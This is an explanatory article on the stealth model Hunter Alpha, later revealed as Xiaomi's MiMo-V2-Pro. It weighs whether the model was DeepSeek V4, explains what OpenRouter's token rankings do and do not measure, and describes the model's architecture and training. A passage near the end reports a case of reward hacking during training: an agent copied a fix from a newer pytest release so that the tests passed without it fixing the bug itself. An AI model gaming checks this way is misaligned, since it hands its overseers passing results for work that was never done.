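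The three clues in DeepSeek's favour give odds of 2 × 1.2 × 2, or 4.8 to 1, which is a probability of 83 per cent. The tokenizer mismatch that Ozkul found divides those odds by 20, to 0.24 to 1, or 19 per cent. Someone who had read only the first three clues could reasonably have been fairly confident that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek V4, but it was also reasonable to bet against it if one trusted Ozkul's finding.

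Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent once the developer is known, and these clues are not. A company that trained its model on DeepSeek's output might have picked up both the reasoning style and the stated cutoff, so the cutoff should add little or no weight once the style is counted. The rumours could also have affected how people judged the style. An engineer who has just seen that the size and context window fit the rumours about V4 is more likely to find the reasoning familiar. If the cutoff adds nothing and the style counts for only 1.2 to 1, the three clues bring the probability to 71 per cent instead of 83, and the tokenizer mismatch then lowers it to 11 per cent.

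Repetition creates the same problem on a larger scale. Fifty posts that cite the same specifications are one clue, however convincing they look together.

The starting odds were probably also too high, because many Chinese companies could have built such a model and an earlier guess of V4, in February, had been wrong. With starting odds of 1 to 3, the favourable clues raise the probability that the model was DeepSeek's to 62 per cent, and the mismatch then lowers it to 7 per cent.

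The result depends most on the weight given to the tokenizer clue. The 4.75 per cent in the table covers both the chance that DeepSeek had changed its tokenizer and the chance that Ozkul had made a mistake. Someone who put the combined chance at 25 per cent would treat the mismatch as evidence of only 3.8 to 1 against DeepSeek, and would still give DeepSeek a 56 per cent chance. So a person could have accepted that Ozkul was competent and still believed the DeepSeek theory, if they thought a new generation might well come with a new tokenizer.

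### Did the team's DeepSeek background explain the resemblance?

After Xiaomi came forward, one possible explanation for the familiar reasoning style was that Luo Fuli, the head of the MiMo team, had worked at DeepSeek. Researchers take know-how with them when they change jobs, including which training data they prefer and which experiments have failed. This could have made a Xiaomi model reason somewhat like a DeepSeek one.

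But DeepSeek's ideas also spread through its publications. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, the model behind Ox Alpha, as using DeepSeek Sparse Attention in some layers and connecting its layers in the style of DeepSeek V4. Zhipu could have learned both techniques from DeepSeek's papers without hiring its former employees. Xiaomi could have done the same, so its model could resemble DeepSeek's even if no former DeepSeek employee had worked on it.

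It is also unclear how closely Hunter Alpha resembled DeepSeek's models. The public evidence for a resemblance is mostly Dewhurst's judgement, and Bruckner tested the successor model and found it closer to Qwen. Bruckner's result does not refute Dewhurst's judgement, because Bruckner switched reasoning off and collected one-word answers, while Dewhurst looked at long chains of thought. A fair test would compare the reasoning of Hunter Alpha, several DeepSeek models and several other Chinese models on the same problems, with the names removed. Luo's background is a plausible partial explanation for the similarity, but nobody has properly measured how similar the models are.

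Her background made a DeepSeek-like style less surprising in a Xiaomi model, so even before the reveal, that style would have been weaker evidence that Hunter Alpha came from DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek V4 as released

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). This was a little over six weeks after Hunter Alpha appeared, and in the month the rumours had predicted. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a preview of two models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash.

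| | Rumours about V4 | Hunter Alpha's listing | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Active parameters | | Not stated | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Context window | About 1 million tokens | 1,048,576 tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |

The rumours were right about V4's context window but not its size. Hunter Alpha's listing advertised one trillion parameters, close to what was rumoured for V4. V4-Pro is more than 50% larger than that, and V4-Flash is less than a third of that size. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists the later full release of V4-Pro at 1.7 trillion parameters, even further from the rumour. Hunter Alpha therefore fit the public's expectations of V4 better than V4 itself did. Had people known V4's real size in March, the advertised trillion would have been evidence against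 Hunter Alpha being a DeepSeek model.

Other predictions about V4 were wrong. Many people had expected it to include Engram, a memory system from a DeepSeek research paper, and a form of attention known from a leak. V4 came out with neither, and Kili Technology, which prepares AI training data, had to revise its article on the expected design.

Attention is the part of a model that draws on earlier tokens, and it requires a lot of computation in long texts. The model also stores data about those tokens in memory, called the KV cache. V4-Pro reduces both the computation and the memory needed by alternating two kinds of layer. In Compressed Sparse Attention, the model merges the stored data for every four tokens into one entry, then selects the 1,024 most relevant entries. In Heavily Compressed Attention, it merges the data for every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries, so a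 text of a million tokens becomes about 7,800 entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed.

DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the KV cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. Xiaomi took a different approach to the same problem. According to Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026), 60 of the 70 layers in MiMo-V2.5-Pro attend only to nearby tokens, and the other ten attend to all the preceding text. Two models with the same context window can therefore work quite differently inside.

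DeepSeek's report also settles the main doubt about Ozkul's argument. DeepSeek kept the V3 tokenizer for V4, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and added only a few special tokens for structuring the context. V4 should therefore divide ordinary text just as DeepSeek's older models did. This made comparing Hunter Alpha with those models a sound way to test whether it was V4, although nobody outside DeepSeek could have been sure of that in March.

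## What first place in OpenRouter usage measured

Hunter Alpha topped OpenRouter's daily usage chart while people were still arguing about who had made it. The chart ranks models by the number of tokens they process through OpenRouter, so a model can rank high with few users, no revenue and mediocre results.

### How OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter measures a model's usage by adding its prompt and completion tokens, according to its *AI Model Rankings* (2026), which describes the method as of September 2026. Each daily total covers one day in Coordinated Universal Time, and the weekly chart covers seven days. OpenRouter leaves out requests that a user or app keeps private, and it ranks free and paid versions of a model separately.

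OpenRouter cautions that the rankings "measure adoption, not quality", and that token volume is not a count of requests, users or spending. Models can compare very differently by tokens than by requests. In one week in early November 2026, a model listed as Jev 1.13 received 636 million requests in OpenRouter's 10,000-token length category, about twice as many as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Around that time, GPT-6 Luna was sixth in the weekly token ranking and Jev 1.13 was not in the top ten.

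According to OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models*, the counts come from each provider's own tokenizer, so one company's tokens are not directly comparable with another's. Hunter Alpha's provider also seems to have counted about 2,000 tokens of hidden instructions with every request. If the ranking included those tokens, they made a short question look dozens of times longer but added little to a coding agent's 100,000-token request.

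The chart also covers only OpenRouter, which handled more than a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025). OpenAI's API was averaging about 8.6 trillion, so a model could lead on OpenRouter with a small share of the world's API traffic.

### One agent and ten thousand short chats

A language model keeps no memory of earlier requests, so an agent normally sends it the whole job so far at every step. Suppose the programmer's agent, which is looking for the cause of failing refunds, starts with a request containing 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each step then adds 2,000 tokens for the model's command and the result of running it. The second request is 22,000 tokens long, and the hundredth is 218,000. The average is 119,000, so a hundred requests add up to 11.9 million prompt tokens.

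Now suppose that 10,000 people each ask a chatbot one question of 200 tokens and get an answer of 800.

| | Users | Requests | Prompt tokens | Completion tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working for 100 steps | 1 | 100 | 11,900,000 | 40,000 | 11,940,000 |
| Short chats | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

The programmer's single job adds more tokens to the ranking than all 10,000 people combined. It involves only about 220,000 tokens of different text, but OpenRouter counts each one 54 times on average. A large context window makes this possible. With a window of 128,000 tokens, the agent would have to start shortening its history a little over halfway through the job, and its later requests would be smaller.

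Hunter Alpha's traffic looked more like agent traffic than chat traffic. A copy of its OpenRouter page from the model's first days shows 65 billion prompt tokens and 4.02 billion completion tokens for one day, a ratio of 16 to 1. An undated copy of the page for the released MiMo-V2-Pro shows 244 billion prompt tokens and 1.87 billion completion tokens, a ratio of 130 to 1.

Much of this text was probably repeated. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) reports that prompts made up 98.8 per cent of the tokens for a later Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, and that its cache hit rate was 94.4 per cent. A cache hit means that the provider has recently processed the same text and can reuse the work, but OpenRouter's chart still counts the text again.

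A few heavy users can dominate a token total. The programmer Simon Willison found what looked like an example in the statistics for his own OpenRouter plugin. On one day in August 2025, Qwen3 14B handled 480 million of the 520 million tokens sent by the plugin's users. Willison guessed that "someone" had been running a lot of traffic through the model. Nobody has published a user count for Hunter Alpha, so there is no way to tell how widely its use was spread.

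### From 160 billion tokens to a trillion

Citing OpenRouter's statistics, Reuters' first article on the mystery reported that Hunter Alpha had processed more than 160 billion tokens "as of Sunday", 15 March. Three days later, Xiaomi wrote that the model had topped the daily chart for several days and passed a trillion tokens in total.

If both figures are running totals, average daily usage would have risen almost ninefold. The model would have processed 32 billion tokens a day from 11 to 15 March, then another 840 billion in three days, or 280 billion a day, to reach a trillion by the 18th.

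OpenRouter's data do not support such a jump. The copy of Hunter Alpha's page from its first days already lists 69 billion tokens in one day, more than twice the supposed average. AI CERTs' *Hunter Alpha Boosts Data Processing Capabilities*, a blog post from a company that sells AI certifications, cites an OpenRouter snapshot from 12 March with 125 billion prompt tokens and 3.82 billion completion tokens. The blog is a weak source, but if its numbers are right and the two snapshots cover different days, they alone total 198 billion tokens.

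The two snapshots very probably cover different days. OpenRouter labels the panel "Total usage per day", and the snapshot with more prompt tokens has fewer completion tokens. The snapshots can't be successive readings of a running total, because neither count could then go down.

The simplest explanation is that Reuters' 160 billion was also a daily figure, which the article presented as a total. If Hunter Alpha processed 69 billion tokens on 11 March, 129 billion on the 12th and 160 billion on each of the six days from the 13th to the 18th, the total would be 1.16 trillion. That fits Xiaomi's claim without a sudden jump, and it fits Xiaomi's description of usage as growing steadily. These daily values are partly guesswork, because the first snapshot has no exact date and no daily series is available for the whole week.

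A later figure also supports Xiaomi's total. AI Engineer Programming's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* lists Hunter Alpha at 1.57 trillion tokens in a snapshot from the week of 16 March, apparently in a column of monthly totals. The article is a repost of uncertain quality, so it is weak evidence. Hunter Alpha had plausibly processed more than a trillion tokens by the reveal, but the ninefold rise probably never happened.

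Another set of figures is almost certainly wrong. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, reported that Hunter Alpha had handled 1.27 million requests, with 114.6 billion prompt tokens and 563.8 billion completion tokens. At those figures, the average completion would be about 444,000 tokens, the length of several novels, and about five times as long as the average prompt. OpenRouter's snapshots instead show more prompt tokens than completion tokens. If the last figure should be 563.8 million, the average request had about 90,000 prompt tokens and 444 completion tokens, which would be normal for a coding agent. But OpenRouter's activity panel for Hunter Alpha no longer displays any data, so neither the correction nor the number of requests can be confirmed.

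Hunter Alpha's total would be less impressive today. In November 2026 another stealth model, Crouton Alpha, processed 834 billion tokens on OpenRouter in one day and ranked eighth.

### Who sent the traffic

Reuters reported that much of the activity came from software development tools and from agent frameworks such as OpenClaw. Xiaomi said the leading applications were all coding tools. Neither account gives token counts for individual applications in its text, and OpenRouter's page for Hunter Alpha no longer lists any.

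The two accounts are compatible, because people also use general agent frameworks for programming. But OpenRouter can credit usage to an application only if its requests include an optional identifying label. Well-known coding tools send this label automatically and quickly written scripts often do not, so the list of top applications favours established tools.

Coding tools also use a lot of tokens wherever they run. In OpenRouter's September 2026 list of top applications across all models, three of the top four were coding tools (Claude Code, Kilo Code and Cline), and the other was Hermes Agent, a general-purpose agent. So the coding tools at the top of Hunter Alpha's list show that programmers were trying it in their usual software, as one would expect with any capable model on the platform.

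### Does heavy use show that a model is reliable?

Xiaomi went further, writing that the dominance of coding tools confirmed the model's "high usability and reliability in real development workflows". The claim has some merit. Programmers notice quickly when a model breaks their code or sends badly formed commands, and they had other free models to choose from if Hunter Alpha wasted their time. Several days at the top of the chart therefore suggest that it worked well enough for many tasks, or at least for a few very large ones.

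But the chart also counts failures, which can raise the total. In the refund example, suppose that the job needs 100 successful steps, that every failed step adds as much text as a successful one, and that the agent tries again after each failure. Xiaomi measured the success rates below for MiMo-V2-Flash's tool calls in February and January.

| Success rate per step | Requests needed, on average | Approximate total tokens |
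|---|---|---|
| 97% | 103 | 12.6 million |
| 64% | 156 | 27.4 million |

The less reliable model uses more than twice as many tokens to finish the same job. In practice, many users would give up on it, which would lower its total, and the chart shows only the net result of these two effects.

Hunter Alpha was free, which weakens the inference further. Its users lacked the financial reason that paying developers have to stop an agent stuck in a loop or to send easy jobs to a cheaper model. Some may also have used it for bulk jobs they would never have paid for, such as summarising thousands of old files.

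The share of jobs that agents finished, or the share of users who came back the following week, would be better evidence of reliability. Neither Xiaomi nor OpenRouter published such figures. Xiaomi would have needed OpenRouter's help to calculate at least the second, since a provider does not necessarily know which requests come from the same person. The closest available substitute is how usage changed once people had to pay.

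### When MiMo-V2-Pro stopped being free

MiMo-V2-Pro had a price on OpenRouter from its release on 18 March, but Xiaomi arranged a free week through five agent frameworks, and free access seems to have continued until around the start of April. First place in late March was therefore still not evidence that developers were choosing to pay for the model.

Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* ranked MiMo-V2-Pro first for the week of 16 to 22 March. That ranking combined Hunter Alpha's usage with the released model's, as Wallstreetcn's *the usage of domestic models has surpassed that of American models* (2026) shows. OpenRouter normally ranks the two separately.

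The released model's weekly totals then rose and fell sharply. The first three rows below come from two weekly charts, one from late March and one from about a week later. The fourth is from OpenRouter's chart for early April, and the last two are from Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site. Two figures are calculated from percentage changes in the sources. Some of the later weeks may overlap.

| Seven-day period | MiMo-V2-Pro's tokens | Rank |
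|---|---|---|
| Around the launch | About 0.23 trillion (calculated) | |
| Late March | 3.28 trillion | 1st |
| Around the start of April | 4.79 trillion | 1st |
| Early April | 1.76 trillion | 2nd |
| The following week | About 0.6 trillion (calculated) | |
| Mid-April | 1.15 trillion | 4th |

Usage fell by almost 90 per cent from the highest of these totals to the lowest, then nearly doubled. The end of free access is an obvious cause, but two other things happened in the same few days.

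Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus on Thursday 2 April, and OpenRouter offered a free version. By Saturday it led the daily chart with more than 1.4 trillion tokens, a platform record, according to *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026), published by China's trade promotion council (CCPIT). People who wanted a free model for their agents could use Qwen3.6-Plus instead of MiMo-V2-Pro, which was just beginning to cost money.

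On 3 April, Xiaomi started selling monthly subscriptions that worked with OpenClaw, Claude Code and other tools. CnTechPost's *Xiaomi's MiMo AI model hits 1 trillion daily token milestone* (2026) reported the plans along with an announcement by Lei Jun, Xiaomi's chief executive, that MiMo had passed a trillion tokens in a day on 2 April. MiMo-V2-Pro was averaging less than 0.7 trillion a day on OpenRouter around then, so Lei's figure probably included Xiaomi's own platform and other channels. OpenRouter's chart would no longer have counted developers who switched to a subscription, even though they still used the model, so the fall in the table may be larger than the fall in total use.

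The mid-April figure is better evidence of demand than Hunter Alpha's first place, because users generally had to pay by then. Usage of over a trillion tokens a week suggests that many developers found the model worth its price. That was less than a quarter of the peak, so much of the earlier traffic probably depended on free access.

The ranking also changes when companies are compared by revenue. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) estimated each company's share of spending by multiplying its tokens by an average price. In the four weeks to mid-April, Xiaomi had 13.0 per cent of the tokens and 9.0 per cent of the estimated spending, while Anthropic had 12.3 per cent of the tokens and 46.3 per cent of the spending. The method probably overstates Xiaomi's share of spending, because those four weeks include the free period and the calculation appears to assign a price to free tokens.

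MiMo-V2-Pro's usage on OpenRouter later fell. One copy of OpenRouter's page shows it at 32.6 billion tokens a week, and another ranks it 73rd. By then developers could use newer Xiaomi models. MiMo-V2.5 was sixth in OpenRouter's weekly ranking in September 2026, with 7.96 trillion tokens, several times what Hunter Alpha processed in the week it was listed anonymously.

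## How MiMo-V2-Pro is built

Xiaomi published only a short outline of MiMo-V2-Pro's design at launch. According to Xiaomi, the model has more than a trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token, and a context window of up to a million tokens. It uses the same hybrid attention as MiMo-V2-Flash, but with a ratio of 7:1 between the two kinds of attention layer, up from 5:1. A small module drafts tokens ahead of the main model to speed up output. Xiaomi did not give the number of layers or experts, or the amount of training text.

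Much more is public about the models that came before and after MiMo-V2-Pro. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the predecessor in detail. The successor came out in April 2026, and Xiaomi published its parameters along with a specifications page, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*. The successor has 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active. These counts match what Xiaomi disclosed about MiMo-V2-Pro, so the successor is the best available guide to MiMo-V2-Pro's internals, although Xiaomi has not said that the two models share a design.

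### Mixture of experts

A language model of this type is a stack of layers, and every token passes through all of them in order. The model represents each token as a list of numbers (6,144 in MiMo-V2.5-Pro). In each layer, an attention step updates each token's list with information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each list separately.

In a mixture of experts, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A small component called the router scores all the experts and picks those with the highest scores. The layer then adds their outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores. The router picks eight of 384 experts in MiMo-V2.5-Pro and eight of 256 in MiMo-V2-Flash. The first layer of both models instead has a single feed-forward network for all tokens.

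The router learns during training how to choose experts, and it makes a new choice for every token in every layer. The word "refund" might go to eight experts in layer 20 and eight unrelated ones in layer 21. The term "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns one expert to accounting and another to French.

The successor's published dimensions imply that its experts have about a trillion parameters in total, if they follow the usual design. Each expert would then have three 6,144-by-2,048 matrices, or about 38 million parameters, and there are 384 experts in each of 69 layers.

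| Part of MiMo-V2.5-Pro | All parameters | Active for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1,000 billion | 21 billion |
| Attention | 19 billion | 19 billion |
| Everything else | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Total | 1,021 billion | 42 billion |

The totals agree with Xiaomi's. The model uses about 4 per cent of its parameters for each token, so it needs far less computation than it would if it used all of them.

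The design does not save memory in the same way, because the next token may need any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, the format in which Xiaomi published most of the successor, the experts take up about a terabyte. vLLM's *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, a guide to running the successor, calls for eight NVIDIA H200 chips, which have 1,128 GB of memory in total. That leaves roughly 100 GB for everything else.

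The router also has to spread the work. If it sent most tokens to the same few experts, the chips holding those experts would be overloaded while the others sat idle. Xiaomi therefore trains its models to use the experts fairly evenly. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5 Series Inference Full-Link Optimization*, an engineering post about running the later models, reports that the average load while reading prompts was about 85 per cent of that on the busiest chip. Xiaomi considered this even enough that it did no further balancing.

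### Hybrid attention

In the attention step, the model computes for each token three shorter lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token to get a score. It then turns the scores into weights and uses them to average the values. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

The programmer's agent, looking for the cause of failing refunds, is about to write a line of code that calls a function it read 150,000 tokens earlier. If the current query matches the keys from that passage, the model can use information from it about what the function expects.

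With full attention, the model compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. For a million-token text, each head in each layer makes about 550 billion comparisons. With sliding-window attention, the model compares each token only with the most recent tokens, 128 in both MiMo-V2-Flash and MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Each head in each such layer makes about 134 million comparisons for the same text, roughly 1/4,000 as many.

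A windowed layer cannot attend as far back as the function, so a hybrid model also has some layers with full attention. The windowed layers can handle local patterns such as grammar and matching brackets, while the full layers retrieve information from further back. A ratio of 7:1 means seven windowed layers for every full one.

This ratio is between windowed and full layers, and every token goes through all of them. A windowed layer covers the latest 128 tokens whether or not they are relevant, and a full layer covers the whole text. VentureBeat misinterpreted the ratio when it compared the model to a researcher who skims 85 per cent of the data and concentrates on the most relevant 15 per cent.

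Small windows have a drawback. The weights in ordinary attention must add up to 100 per cent, even if none of the 128 tokens is useful. MiMo-V2-Flash avoids this with an attention sink, a learned number for each head that takes up some of the weight:

*weight of token j = exp(score of j) / (exp(sink) + sum of exp(score) over all tokens in the window)*

Suppose a window has three irrelevant tokens, each with a score of 0. Without the sink, each gets a weight of 33 per cent. With a sink score of 3, each gets about 4 per cent, so the head can largely ignore all three.

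Xiaomi tested these choices on a smaller model with 32 billion parameters and no experts. It trained four versions on 250 billion tokens, extended their context to 32,768 tokens with another 40 billion, and then trained them on examples of long-context work and reasoning. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives these scores, among others:

| Test | Full attention only | Hybrid, window of 128, no sink | Hybrid, window of 128, sink | Hybrid, window of 512, sink |
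|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.3 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 54.7 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 54.9 |
| NoLiMa (finding facts in long texts) | 49.7 | | 51.2 | 38.5 |
| MRCR (recalling parts of long conversations) | 32.5 | | 34.4 | 19.6 |
| Average of three harder reasoning tests | 42.4 | | 46.3 | |

The hybrid did worse than full attention on most of the general tests without the sink, but with it, the hybrid matched or beat full attention on all four long-context tests. Surprisingly, the larger window did much worse on three of those four. Xiaomi hypothesizes that a 128-token window forces the model to handle distant information in the full-attention layers, while a 512-token window makes the split between the two kinds of layer less clear.

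The experiment is better evidence for the general design than for MiMo-V2-Pro's version of it. The test models handled texts 1/32 the length of MiMo-V2-Pro's context window, and the published scores have no margins of error. Xiaomi did not publish a comparison of different ratios. It acknowledges in its report that too many windowed layers substantially harmed performance in earlier research, so the move to 7:1 carried some risk.

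Xiaomi had also considered linear attention, which saves computation by condensing all earlier text into a fixed-size summary. The company reported in its *MiMo-V2-Flash* release note that sliding windows had done better overall in its experiments and were easier to fit into existing software.

According to VentureBeat, Luo Fuli, the head of the MiMo team, said the team made these structural decisions months in advance, and that those choices became an advantage when the industry moved to agents faster than expected. The dates are consistent with this, since MiMo-V2-Flash already had hybrid attention and multi-token prediction in December 2025, before OpenClaw became popular.

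### Seven to one or six to one

Xiaomi gives a ratio of 7:1 for MiMo-V2-Pro and 6:1 for its successor.

| | MiMo-V2-Flash | MiMo-V2-Pro | MiMo-V2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 309 billion | Over 1 trillion | 1.02 trillion |
| Active parameters | 15 billion | 42 billion | 42 billion |
| Stated ratio of windowed to full layers | 5:1 | 7:1 | 6:1 |
| Windowed layers | 39 | Not stated | 60 |
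| Full-attention layers | 9 | Not stated | 10 |
| Window size | 128 tokens | Not stated | 128 tokens |
| Experts in each layer after the first | 256 | Not stated | 384 |
| Experts used per token | 8 | Not stated | 8 |

None of Xiaomi's descriptions explains the difference. Its report on the next generation, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), doesn't either, although that generation's Pro model still has 70 layers, ten of them with full attention.

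The order of the layers may explain the two ratios. MiMo-V2.5-Pro begins and ends with a full layer, and its ten full layers separate the 60 windowed ones into nine groups, six with seven layers and three with six. "7:1" therefore describes most of the groups, while "6:1" describes the model as a whole.

Xiaomi gave MiMo-V2-Flash's ratio as 5:1 because most of its groups had five windowed layers, but the overall ratio of 39 to 9 is closer to 4:1. If Xiaomi described its next model the same way, MiMo-V2-Pro could have exactly the same layers as its own successor. This is only a guess, and Xiaomi may instead have changed some layers between MiMo-V2-Pro and its successor.

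The matching parameter counts do not settle the question, because windowed and full layers in MiMo-V2.5-Pro have almost the same number of parameters. Converting one kind to the other would leave both totals almost unchanged.

### How much memory a million tokens need

The KV cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. A full layer must keep them for the whole text, while a windowed layer can discard everything outside the last 128 tokens.

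MiMo-V2.5-Pro has eight sets of keys and values in each layer. A key has 192 numbers and a value has 128. At two bytes per number, one token takes up

8 × (192 + 128) × 2 = 5,120 bytes in each layer.

For the full context of 1,048,576 tokens, each full-attention layer therefore needs about 5.4 GB of memory, and the ten together need about 54 GB. The 60 windowed layers add only 0.04 GB in total, however long the text is. If all 70 layers had full attention, they would need about 376 GB.

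| Length of text | MiMo-V2.5-Pro's cache | If all 70 layers had full attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 0.09 GB | 0.37 GB |
| 32,768 tokens | 1.7 GB | 11.7 GB |
| 218,000 tokens | 11.2 GB | 78 GB |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 54 GB | 376 GB |

The 218,000-token row corresponds to the hundredth request of the agent investigating the refunds. The eight H200 chips have about 100 GB left after loading the parameters, so they could run several such jobs at once. If every layer used full attention, only one job would fit, and a million-token request would be too large.

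The figures are the same for MiMo-V2-Pro if it has the same layers. If exactly one in eight of 70 layers had full attention, the cache for a million tokens would be about 47 GB instead of 54 GB. Storing each number in one byte would halve these figures.

MiMo-V2.5-Pro also saves memory by sharing keys and values among attention heads. Each layer has 128 heads with their own queries, but each group of 16 heads shares one set of keys and values. Without this sharing, the ten full layers would need about 860 GB for a million tokens.

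A smaller cache also speeds up text generation. For each new token, the chips read the cache from memory, and with a long text this can take longer than reading the active parameters. Xiaomi estimates that hybrid attention reduces both the cache and the attention computation to about a seventh. Among the Chinese models that Xiaomi compared, only DeepSeek's V4 models had smaller caches.

Xiaomi did not get the full benefit at first. When it opened its API, it ran its models on a version of SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, that stored the whole text even for windowed layers. Xiaomi later split the cache into one part for each kind of layer, which kept the windowed part small and let the system store nearly five times as much text while writing answers. Xiaomi doesn't say when it finished this work, so Hunter Alpha may have run less efficiently in March than its design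 allowed.

Agents benefit most from cache reuse because they resend the whole job at every step. Reuse is harder with windowed layers, which may have discarded their data for the first 200,000 tokens of a request while the full layers still have theirs. Xiaomi's system therefore reuses cached data only up to a point where the windowed layers still have data for the previous 128 tokens. Xiaomi reports reusing an average of 93 per cent of the input with the main agent frameworks.

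### Multi-token prediction

A language model normally generates one token at a time. For each token, the chips spend most of their time reading parameters and cached data from memory, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle. Multi-token prediction uses this spare capacity. A small module drafts the next few tokens, then the main model checks them all at once, which takes only a little longer than generating a single token.

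Suppose the refund agent has written "The refund fails because the" and the module drafts "payment date is". The main model also predicts "payment", but then predicts "token" instead of "date". It keeps "payment", adds "token" and discards "date is". One pass has then produced two tokens instead of one. If all three drafted tokens had matched, it would have produced four, because the main model always adds one of its own. A bad draft wastes time, but the main model still determines the final text.

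MiMo-V2-Flash has three drafting layers, with about 330 million parameters each. They have no experts and use only windowed attention, which keeps them fast. In Xiaomi's tests, the main model produced an average of about 3.6 tokens per pass on web development tasks. It produced fewer on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because the drafts are better when the next token is easier to predict. The results closely fit this formula:

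*tokens per pass = 4 × (1 − 0.58 × H^0.58)*

*H* is the cross-entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. The formula gives 3.6 tokens per pass when *H* is 0.05 and 2.8 when it is 0.3. Code tends to be more predictable than other text, so the method suits coding agents.

The gain in speed is smaller than the number of tokens per pass, because drafting and checking take time. At 3.6 tokens per pass, MiMo-V2-Flash generated text 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as without drafting, depending on how many requests it handled at once. Across all the conditions in the technical report, the speedup ranged from 1.8 to 2.7 times. Xiaomi gave a range of 2.5 to 3.7 times in the release note, but the upper end looks too high for ordinary use.

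Xiaomi says MiMo-V2-Pro has "a lightweight MTP (Multi-Token Prediction) layer" but doesn't say how much it speeds up output. A single layer that drafts one token could at most double the number of tokens generated per pass. But Xiaomi's wording may not rule out more layers, since it trained MiMo-V2-Flash with one drafting layer and later copied it to make two more. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has three, and Xiaomi says they roughly triple its output speed.

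Drafting also had a fault when Xiaomi first ran the V2.5 models. The drafting layers did not process the user's prompt, so for the first 128 tokens of each answer they worked from invalid data, and the main model accepted very few of their drafts. Agents' answers are often short, so the fault removed much of the benefit of drafting. After fixing it, Xiaomi measured speedups of 2.3 times for the first 128 tokens and 1.5 times for the next 128. Xiaomi does not say whether MiMo-V2-Pro had the same fault.

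### Pre-training and the long context

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Xiaomi has not said how much text it used for MiMo-V2-Pro. MiMo-V2-Flash and MiMo-V2.5-Pro both had 27 trillion tokens, and Xiaomi describes three stages for the former:

| Stage | Tokens | Text | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 22 trillion | Web pages, books, academic papers, code and other sources | 32,768 |
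| Code and reasoning | 4 trillion | More code, and about 5% artificial reasoning examples | 32,768 |
| Context extension | 1 trillion | More text with links between distant passages | 262,144 |

Training mostly on shorter texts takes less compute, but the model must then learn to handle longer distances between tokens. It encodes position by rotating parts of each query and key through an angle that depends on where the token is. Slower rotations make distant positions easier to tell apart. For the last stage, Xiaomi slowed the rotations in the full layers by raising the base frequency from 640,000 to 5 million. The windowed layers didn't need this change because they never reach back more than 128 tokens.

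The base version of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has not been trained to follow instructions, has a context window of 256,000 tokens. The finished version has a window of a million, so Xiaomi must have extended it in later training. Xiaomi may have done the same for MiMo-V2-Pro, but it has not published an account of this. A model can accept a million tokens without using them well, and Xiaomi later reported that MiMo-V2-Pro scored zero on a graph-search test at that length.

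### Training the model to act as an agent

Xiaomi says it trained MiMo-V2-Pro further with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on "complex and diverse Agent scaffolds". A scaffold here is an agent framework such as OpenClaw.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi used millions of examples covering conversation, reasoning, programming and agent tasks. Xiaomi's own specialised models generated the answers.

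In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores. To train MiMo-V2-Flash on programming, Xiaomi used bugs that people had reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model could run commands, replace text in files and signal that it had finished. The training system then scored the edited program by running automatic tests on it. Xiaomi did not specify which steps to follow, so the model had to find a good method itself.

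The training covered about 120,000 programming tasks, 150,000 web searches and 50,000 tasks with other tools. Xiaomi built the programming environments automatically, in eight programming languages, and succeeded in 70 per cent of its attempts. It reports that training on programming tasks also improved the model's mathematics and general reasoning. For MiMo-V2-Pro, Xiaomi says only that it used a broader range of agent tasks.

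Training with several scaffolds is useful because a model that has practised with only one may learn habits that depend on that scaffold's tools and instructions, as *MiMo-V2.6* explains. Such habits would have been a serious weakness in Hunter Alpha, because its users ran it in many different coding tools.

Automatic tests can also reward the wrong behaviour. In one example from the work on MiMo-V2.6, the agent had to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a program for testing software. It installed a newer version and looked there for the fix. Copying the answer can pass the tests without teaching the model to fix bugs. In response, Xiaomi blocked network access and removed traces of the solutions from the training environments. It has not said how common the problem was when it trained MiMo-V2-Pro.

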